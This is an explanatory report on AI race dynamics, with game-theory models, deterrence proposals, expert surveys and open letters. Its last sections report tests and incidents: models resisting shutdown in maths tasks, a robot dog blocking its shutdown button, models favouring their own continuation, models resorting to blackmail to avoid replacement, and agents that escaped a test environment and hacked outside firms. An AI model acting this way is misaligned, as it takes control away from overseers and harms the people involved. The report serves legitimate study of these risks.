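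As researchers hand over more of their work to AI, they could become less able to notice problems, because they have fewer chances to find faults and less practice at it. A misaligned system could also pass on its faults by interfering with the training of its successors. Outsiders might not know that an intelligence explosion had begun, because companies use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules do not adequately cover such use. They therefore want governments to agree on warning signs and prepare responses in advance, including ways to pause particular research work in data centres.

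A pause by one country would not stop the others. If a year's progress at today's pace took only five weeks, a state that paused for five weeks could fall the equivalent of a year behind. Rivalry would then become the main obstacle to using whatever time is left.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

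The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

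Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capabilities, which are 1.5 for the leader and 1.1 for the follower. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.7, it scores 0.8. The follower can beat that with a safety just below 0.3, which would give it almost a 30 per cent chance of success. It prefers this to losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, where it scores 1.1. The follower then has nothing to gain from overtaking, because it could match that score only by giving up safety altogether. The leader wins, but with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

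In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 1 would make this race completely safe. Halving the enmity to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety to 0.8 and cut the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, because the follower would then benefit from the leader's success.

The result changes if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The two effects balance when

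s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals therefore mean less safety. The shortcut helps a team overtake just as much as before, but the team is less likely to be the winner whose shortcuts cause a disaster.

With µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

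| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when a shortcut would help them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and two teams that know they are close in capability both have a reason to cut corners. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, if skill matters far more than shortcuts and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

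The finding that revealing everyone's capabilities is the most dangerous option holds only when capability almost settles who wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that the more capable team always wins in the original model, although research also involves luck. When they add enough luck, the race becomes completely safe, because a small gain in speed is no longer worth the risk of an accident. In races where capability matters less, revealing capabilities is safer than keeping them private. They also let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, and find that this makes disaster more likely, since each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

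Secrecy could also make it harder for rivals to agree on a slower pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. In the model, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and a slower pace is harder to maintain when capabilities are hidden. Armstrong and colleagues' result is therefore a poor argument for keeping AI programmes secret.

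People seem to respond to competition roughly as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their competitor had done so, and their position in the race affected their choices. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain this behaviour. These results came from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only modest evidence of how governments would behave, since governments can negotiate, spy on each other and change their minds over several years.

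### The security dilemma and three dangers

A race can begin even if no state wants to dominate the others. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. A government might build a large AI programme only to avoid falling behind. Its rival can see the programme but not the motive, so it speeds up its own work in case the programme one day becomes a threat. The first government then takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

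AI makes the dilemma worse because even developers struggle to measure what an AI system can do, whereas satellites can photograph missile silos. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two states might therefore disagree about who is stronger, and both go to war expecting to win. They identify three dangers for a country that races.

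A country that chooses to race might lose. The United States, for example, could provoke China into an all-out effort and then end up behind.

The race might also start a war. States have sometimes attacked a rising rival before it became too strong. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not destroy a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think a government that saw a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan is an obvious flashpoint, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

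Losing control of the technology itself is a danger with no precedent in earlier arms races. Haste leaves less time for alignment research, and rivals are less willing to share what they learn. One careless developer is also enough to cause a loss of control. When many actors judge for themselves whether a step is safe, the least cautious decides for everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. For example, if ten developers each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system was safe, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them went ahead. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 general AI projects in 37 countries, though few would have had the resources to build a leading system today.

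### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world depended on staying ahead of China. That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI.

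Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind this view: that general AI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else, that a country's safety depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is already racing to build it or soon will be.

Supporters of racing also have answers to the worry about safety. Alignment researchers may need advanced systems to study, and perhaps to help with the research, so slowing AI progress might also slow alignment research. Aschenbrenner added that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, while a country in a close race would risk falling behind if it did so. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead does make the leader more careful. But a larger lead is hard to get, because the rival responds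 to the attempt.

### Whether racing is in a state's own interest

The case for racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it with payoffs to one state, and then revise them in three steps:

| Payoffs to one state | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
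|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers such as nuclear war, misuse of an AI that obeys its owner, and loss of control. Better alignment would not remove all of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines safety research. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. A test that reveals a dangerous system is also of little use to a country that will not stop.

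The second revision is that a small lead in AI might not let a state dominate its rivals. It might need a large lead, and rivals have ways to catch up, including theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently keep determined state spies from stealing their models. An intelligence explosion could quickly create a large lead, but it would also increase the chance that no human government controlled the winning system.

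Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy under the third row's payoffs. This is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. A government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the last revision, which adds the benefits of working together on safety.

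In the last row, holding back is best if the rival also holds back, and racing is best if the rival races. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so holding back is better when p exceeds one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and only their order matters to the argument, but the calculation shows why trust matters, since a government that is almost certain its rival is racing would still race.

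That conclusion depends on whether losing is worse than a race. In the table it is, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory. If the chance of extinction in a race is high enough, a state does better to hold back even when its rival does not. A leader who considers foreign domination as bad as death will never accept this. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely loss of control is, which game theory cannot settle.

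No state gains from its opponent losing control of a superintelligence, so even bitter rivals have a reason to share methods that prevent it. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would be harder when a technique makes an AI both safer and more useful, because it might help a rival catch up.

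### Whether superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence

The value of winning the race to build general AI depends heavily on whether rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that can is hard to dominate, however advanced its enemy's software. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The state that had superintelligence could then attack without fear of retaliation.

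The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He is also sceptical of planning around a machine whose abilities are by definition beyond our understanding. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine but still likely, as viruses were before modern medicine.

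Fearon's doubt weakens the case for racing. If a nuclear power could keep its deterrent even after losing the race, it would have less to fear from a rival's success and less reason to attack first. A nuclear deterrent offers less protection against a misaligned AI, which might not care about retaliation, or might work through people instead of launching an attack. Governments could also start a war even if they are wrong about the technology. Rendall and colleagues warn that states that merely fear losing their deterrent may be quicker to fire in a crisis.

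### Whether China is racing

The fourth assumption of the case for racing is an empirical one, that China is racing for superintelligence, and researchers dispute it. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum both cite, concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in China's public statements or in available evidence on investment. Much of the lobbying comes from US technology companies, which could benefit from lighter regulation.

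Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments had invested relatively little in leading systems as of 2025, that researchers still move between countries, and that developers release many advanced models openly. This openness contrasts with the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

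This is decent evidence that the Chinese state is not in an open, all-out race. It is weaker evidence against a secret programme, which would be designed to leave few public traces, and it reveals little about what private companies intend. China's position could also change. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence, and they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

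### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to stop a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, states would threaten to disable any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. A state would start with covert sabotage, could move on to open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected its rivals to disable its project, none would have a reason to begin.

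The proposal does not require rivals to trust each other, and it could buy time for safety research. But it does require each state to know what its rival is doing. Nuclear tests are hard to hide, whereas a data centre used to train a superintelligence may look much like one used to train a commercial chatbot. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that mistakenly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular building, and considers firing missiles at it. As algorithms improve, developers may also need fewer chips and be able to spread the work over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence at best.

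States would also have to agree on what AI development would trigger an attack. AI capabilities improve by degrees, and a system that speeds up drug research might also speed up AI research. If one government thinks its rival has crossed the line while the rival thinks it is still well short, the threat fails to deter and the attack looks unprovoked. Both sides must also believe that the other would attack over AI, which is doubtful if their leaders regard superintelligence as fiction.

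The danger of escalation depends on whether the milder methods work. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Companies might use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and a government would probably guard its most important data centres closely. If sabotage stopped working, the only remaining threat would be a military strike, possibly against a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether this would be more likely than an unrestrained race to cause a nuclear war.

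They prefer agreements that states can verify and enforce, for example by inspecting large data centres and imposing sanctions on violators. Such agreements face much the same detection problem, and Rendall and colleagues question whether states would accept enough monitoring. However, a state mistakenly accused during an inspection would have time to respond.

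## Expert warnings and surveys of expert opinion

Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so a government deciding whether to slow AI development has to rely heavily on expert judgement. For decades the warnings came from a few academics, but by 2026 they also came from the heads of leading AI companies, who were raising money to build the technology. Surveys show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but the figures depend on who answers and how the question is worded.

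### The early warnings

Turing predicted that machines would take control. He argued that they would soon outstrip their makers because, unlike people, they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good was more hopeful. He thought the first machine to surpass people would be the last invention they needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

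In a 1960 article in *Science*, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a machine that learns to plan a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener also warned that machines could act too fast for people to step in. His war-planning machine would be dangerous even without general intelligence or a wish to survive, because its operators gave it the wrong measure of success.

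These warnings rested on argument because no such system existed to observe, but the people making them had no AI products to sell.

### The public statements

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which is reproduced in the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* It gives no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it. It mentions nuclear war only as a comparison and makes no claim about military AI.

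In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The preamble lists national security risks among its concerns. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and religious leaders. The signatures are good evidence of broad support for a ban, but most signatories had no special knowledge of AI.

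More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They saw a real risk that automated research would accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They added that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

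They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a pause and that its signatories disagree with each other. The request concerns AI research in general, not weapons. In a separate letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on its use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

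### Warnings from the heads of companies

A week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt.

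In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down, both because of the same incident and because AI had begun to speed up AI research. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and possibly cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage of 300 billion dollars scores about 78 on Stix and colleagues' scale, which makes it a bounded loss of control rather than extinction. Amodei expected the possible damage to grow if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

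He proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying the models' alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In a November 2026 follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September.

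In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* explains that he meant this to cover the destabilisation of society and severe misuse as well as existential threats, so his figure cannot be compared directly with estimates of the chance of extinction.

When Anthropic filed to go public in autumn 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company said these risks could arise if people misuse or weaponise AI, or if AI replicates or operates with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also said that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Of these warnings from companies and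 their staff, the prospectus links weapons to existential risk most explicitly, though it mentions weapons as one danger among many.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys have advantages over open letters because the organisers choose whom to invite and respondents have to give numbers. The largest is the 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, replied.

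Bengio's *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* quotes the survey's best-known result, that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The result is a range because Grace and colleagues asked about the danger in several ways. The table compares two of their questions with questions from two other surveys.

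| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI authors, 2023 | The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcomes | Median 10% |
| AI experts, 2012–13 | The chance that human-level AI, if built, leads to existential catastrophe | Mean 18% |
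| AI specialists, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The first two rows are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably gave people a specific story to imagine, which made the outcome seem more likely. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can double the median from 5% to 10%.

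Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, the date that Rendall and colleagues cite. When the question was about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating every occupation should take 69 years longer.

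The low response rate adds to the doubt. If 45 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent risk, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if no non-respondents agreed, to about 92 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, because people ignore surveys for many reasons, but the size of the sample does not narrow the range.

In a poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, estimates of existential risk depended heavily on which group was asked. They polled 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Participants at conferences on general AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent on average, while the most cited AI authors put it at 8 per cent. People who attend a conference on general AI already think the subject is important, but they may also know more about it, so the poll cannot show which group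 was closer to the truth.

The last two rows of the table come from a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections over months or a few years. The two groups argued for months and had incentives to persuade each other, yet the specialists' median remained about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The tournament counted only outcomes that left fewer than 5,000 people alive, while the question put to AI authors also included permanent disempowerment.

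In a separate survey, the institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction. Their median answer was a few per cent when they had to give a percentage, but below one in a million when they had to give odds and were shown a list of rare events, such as death by lightning, for comparison. The public probably has less firm views than AI researchers do, but the result is a good reason not to take small differences between percentages seriously.

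### Why some experts are unconvinced

LeCun has called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." He doubts that machines would want to dominate, and he thinks language models are a dead end because they understand the physical world poorly and cannot plan well. Since he made that argument, language models have taken over much of the coding at AI companies, which counts against an early plateau. But coding happens entirely on a computer, so it is a poor test of his point about the physical world. LeCun is also trying to build more capable machines using a different approach. If he succeeds, the question of control will arise for those machines instead.

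Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, shares LeCun's doubts about language models but is more worried about their use. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he argued that a system does not have to be superintelligent to cause serious harm, since people can give an unreliable one too much power. That year he also signed a letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. He considers extinction unlikely, partly because people are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet. The label "sceptic" is misleading, because an officer who accepted all his views would have little fear of a machine takeover but good reason to keep a language model away from targeting.

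Narayanan and Kapoor object to the probability estimates themselves. They argue that a probability deserves weight in policy if it comes from past frequencies, as with car accidents, or from a well-tested theory, as with asteroid impacts. Extinction by AI has neither, so the estimates are personal judgements expressed as percentages. They prefer measures that would make society more resilient whatever the true risk is.

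Critics are right that a median of 5 per cent is not a measurement. But a government that refuses to use numbers still has to make a judgement, because doing nothing is sensible only if the danger is small or nothing would help. Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does, which would be a drawback of the warnings even if they were correct.

### Defence officials and military scholars

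US defence officials have mostly treated falling behind in AI as a greater danger than losing control of it. After Amodei's September essay, the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, told Politico that winning the AI race and staying ahead was probably among the most important military and economic tasks facing the United States, and that the country could not afford to lose. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a runaway AI that hacks websites and damages systems is as much a danger to the Pentagon as to any other organisation. President Trump sided with Meink and said that advanced AI would remain under human control. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava reported Meink's remarks and some of the replies.

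Meink's claim about the value of winning is a reason to race only if the winner can control what it builds, which Amodei and the employees doubt. A defence official is well placed to judge what an adversary might do with a powerful system, but has no special knowledge of whether its developers could control it. Xi Jinping also criticised the essay, calling Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

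In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), the military theorist Ben Zweibelson takes loss of control more seriously. He divides opinion into "boomers", who expect AI to remain a tool, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who think general AI is unstoppable but could bring great benefits if managed carefully. He argues that nuclear weapons do only what people designed them to do, while a general AI could turn against its operators without their noticing. He concludes that ordinary military strategy cannot contain it. He also warns that a state about to build general AI would be most vulnerable just before it could use it, which might tempt a rival to launch a nuclear first strike.

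Even so, Zweibelson wants democracies to win the race with the help of sanctions and export controls. He recognises that the winner's own AI might destroy it, but he considers an authoritarian victory intolerable. Bengio has similar fears but instead warns that a military arms race could make developers careless enough to lose control of AI, which he lists among the threats to national security.

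Zweibelson's article is not independent military evidence of the danger, because it relies heavily on Bostrom, Aschenbrenner, Amodei, and Yudkowsky and Soares. It also misreports a survey by Müller and Bostrom. The experts surveyed put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three on average, but Zweibelson writes that one in three experts expected AI to harm or eliminate humanity. The average could be one in three even if no expert thought such an outcome likely.

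Other military scholars worry about systems weaker than a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, who argues that a machine built to assume its opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also cite James Johnson's warning that states falling behind may be tempted to automate nuclear decisions.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

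Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help his company's reputation and business. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that his concerns are genuine and that outsiders can already verify some of his claims. Alberto reports that reactions to the September essay ranged from calling it marketing before the share sale to saying it did not go nearly far enough. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi also says an earlier essay did not go far enough. He thinks Amodei treated people with greater fears unfairly in it and avoided calling for action that would require sacrifices.

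Warnings could benefit AI companies commercially in several ways. A product that might threaten humanity sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Safety rules can be easier for a large company to meet than for a small one. A slower pace could also protect the leading companies, and Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of the rest. Amodei's proposals partly fit the suspicion that warnings serve commercial interests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants pacing to avoid "sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI" and that he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

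The prospectus is weak evidence for either side. US companies have to tell investors about serious risks and may face lawsuits if they leave one out, so they have a reason to list everything. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic's is still unusually long. It fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The founders' letter to investors is closer to marketing, since it presents the company as a way to help the world avoid AI's dangers.

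Actions that lose a company money are more informative. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal is hard to explain as a sales tactic aimed at the government. Yet Anthropic had not rejected all military and intelligence work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the company had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, but that is his own account.

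Commercial interest cannot explain all of the worry, because Turing, Wiener and Good expressed it long before there was an AI industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Commercial interest better explains support for particular policies, such as a slowdown that keeps today's leading companies ahead. It can also affect sceptics, since LeCun has founded a company developing an alternative to language models. A company's report of its own failures therefore deserves more trust than its forecasts, particularly if outside investigators can check it.

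### What expert agreement is worth

A thousand signatures on a warning are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgments would be, because AI researchers read the same books, work for the same few companies and react to the same incidents. An error in a shared argument could mislead most of them at once.

Their record on easier questions is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. However, the institute found no link between people's accuracy on such short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the results don't show which group's extinction forecasts are more reliable.

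Waiting until 2100 will not settle the disagreement either. Extinction would favour a forecaster who gave it a 3 per cent chance over one who gave it 0.38 per cent by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts. Survival would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only about 1.03, because the two gave it chances of 97 and 99.62 per cent.

Expert opinion can show that the fear of extinction extends beyond a fringe and that no consensus dismisses it. That is enough to justify spending money on precautions. Taken literally, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent amounts to an expected 30 million deaths in a world of eight billion people. But a government cannot use expert opinion to decide how much military advantage to give up for a given reduction in the risk, because the answer would differ several-fold depending on which group it believed. Experts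 are more reliable on questions that can be settled by testing within months, such as whether a particular model will break out of a restricted computer system to finish its task.

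## Tests and incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions

Since 2025, researchers have been able to use real systems to test one prediction of instrumental convergence, which is that a machine will sometimes resist shutdown if it has to stay on to finish its task. Some language models do resist shutdown in tests, though most stop resisting when clearly instructed that shutdown takes priority. In 2026, AI agents also took unauthorised actions against real organisations, mostly while their developers or outside evaluators were testing them.

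### Whether models accept shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a US non-profit organisation, ran the best-known test. They gave language models a series of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut down its machine before it had finished the problems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the team tested 13 models. The three most capable resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

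At that stage, nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. The table shows how often models failed to comply in this test and in two repeats with increasingly clear instructions.

| Test | Model | Runs per version | No instruction about shutdown | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade | GPT-5 | 1,000 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| Palisade | o3 | 1,000 | 88–95% | 2% | – |
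| Palisade | Grok 4 | 1,000 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,000 | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| BlueDot | o4-mini | 100 | – | 15% | 0% |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the second test. Its figures are not directly comparable with Palisade's, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look through the computer's files. With the clearest instructions, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when the researchers added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. When the researchers returned to the original instructions but asked for shutdown only after the maths was finished, all three models complied every time.

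A model that rarely resists shutdown can still get a perfect score in testing. If it resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without resisting once. If an organisation had to stop 10,000 such agents, about 30 would resist.

A participant in a one-week research project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, carried out the third test in December 2025. The 15 per cent in the table compares with 23.4 per cent for the same model in Palisade's larger sample. The participant also noticed that the models Palisade tested resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator sets) than when it came from the user. This is awkward because an organisation would normally put its permanent rules in the system prompt.

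Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a version in which a language model steered a robot dog around a room with a red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. Ten trials with the real robot are too few for a useful estimate, because 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent.

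Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. Most models favoured whichever system's role they had been given in more than 40 per cent of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, and the bias was strongest when the replacement was less than two percentage points better.

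Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as self-preservation, but the models may just have argued for the role they were given, since a replacement that nobody has installed has nothing to preserve yet. The bias fell when models reasoned for longer, from 76.6 to 33.2 per cent in one pair of related models. That is mildly reassuring, given that the most capable models resisted most in Palisade's test.

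### Models facing replacement

Anthropic's 2025 test gave models a reason to do harm. In one version, a model read a fictional company's emails and could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The blogger Simon Willison reports that Anthropic tested 16 models. In at least some cases, models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaked information to competitors or behaved similarly when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate of blackmail, at 96 per cent.

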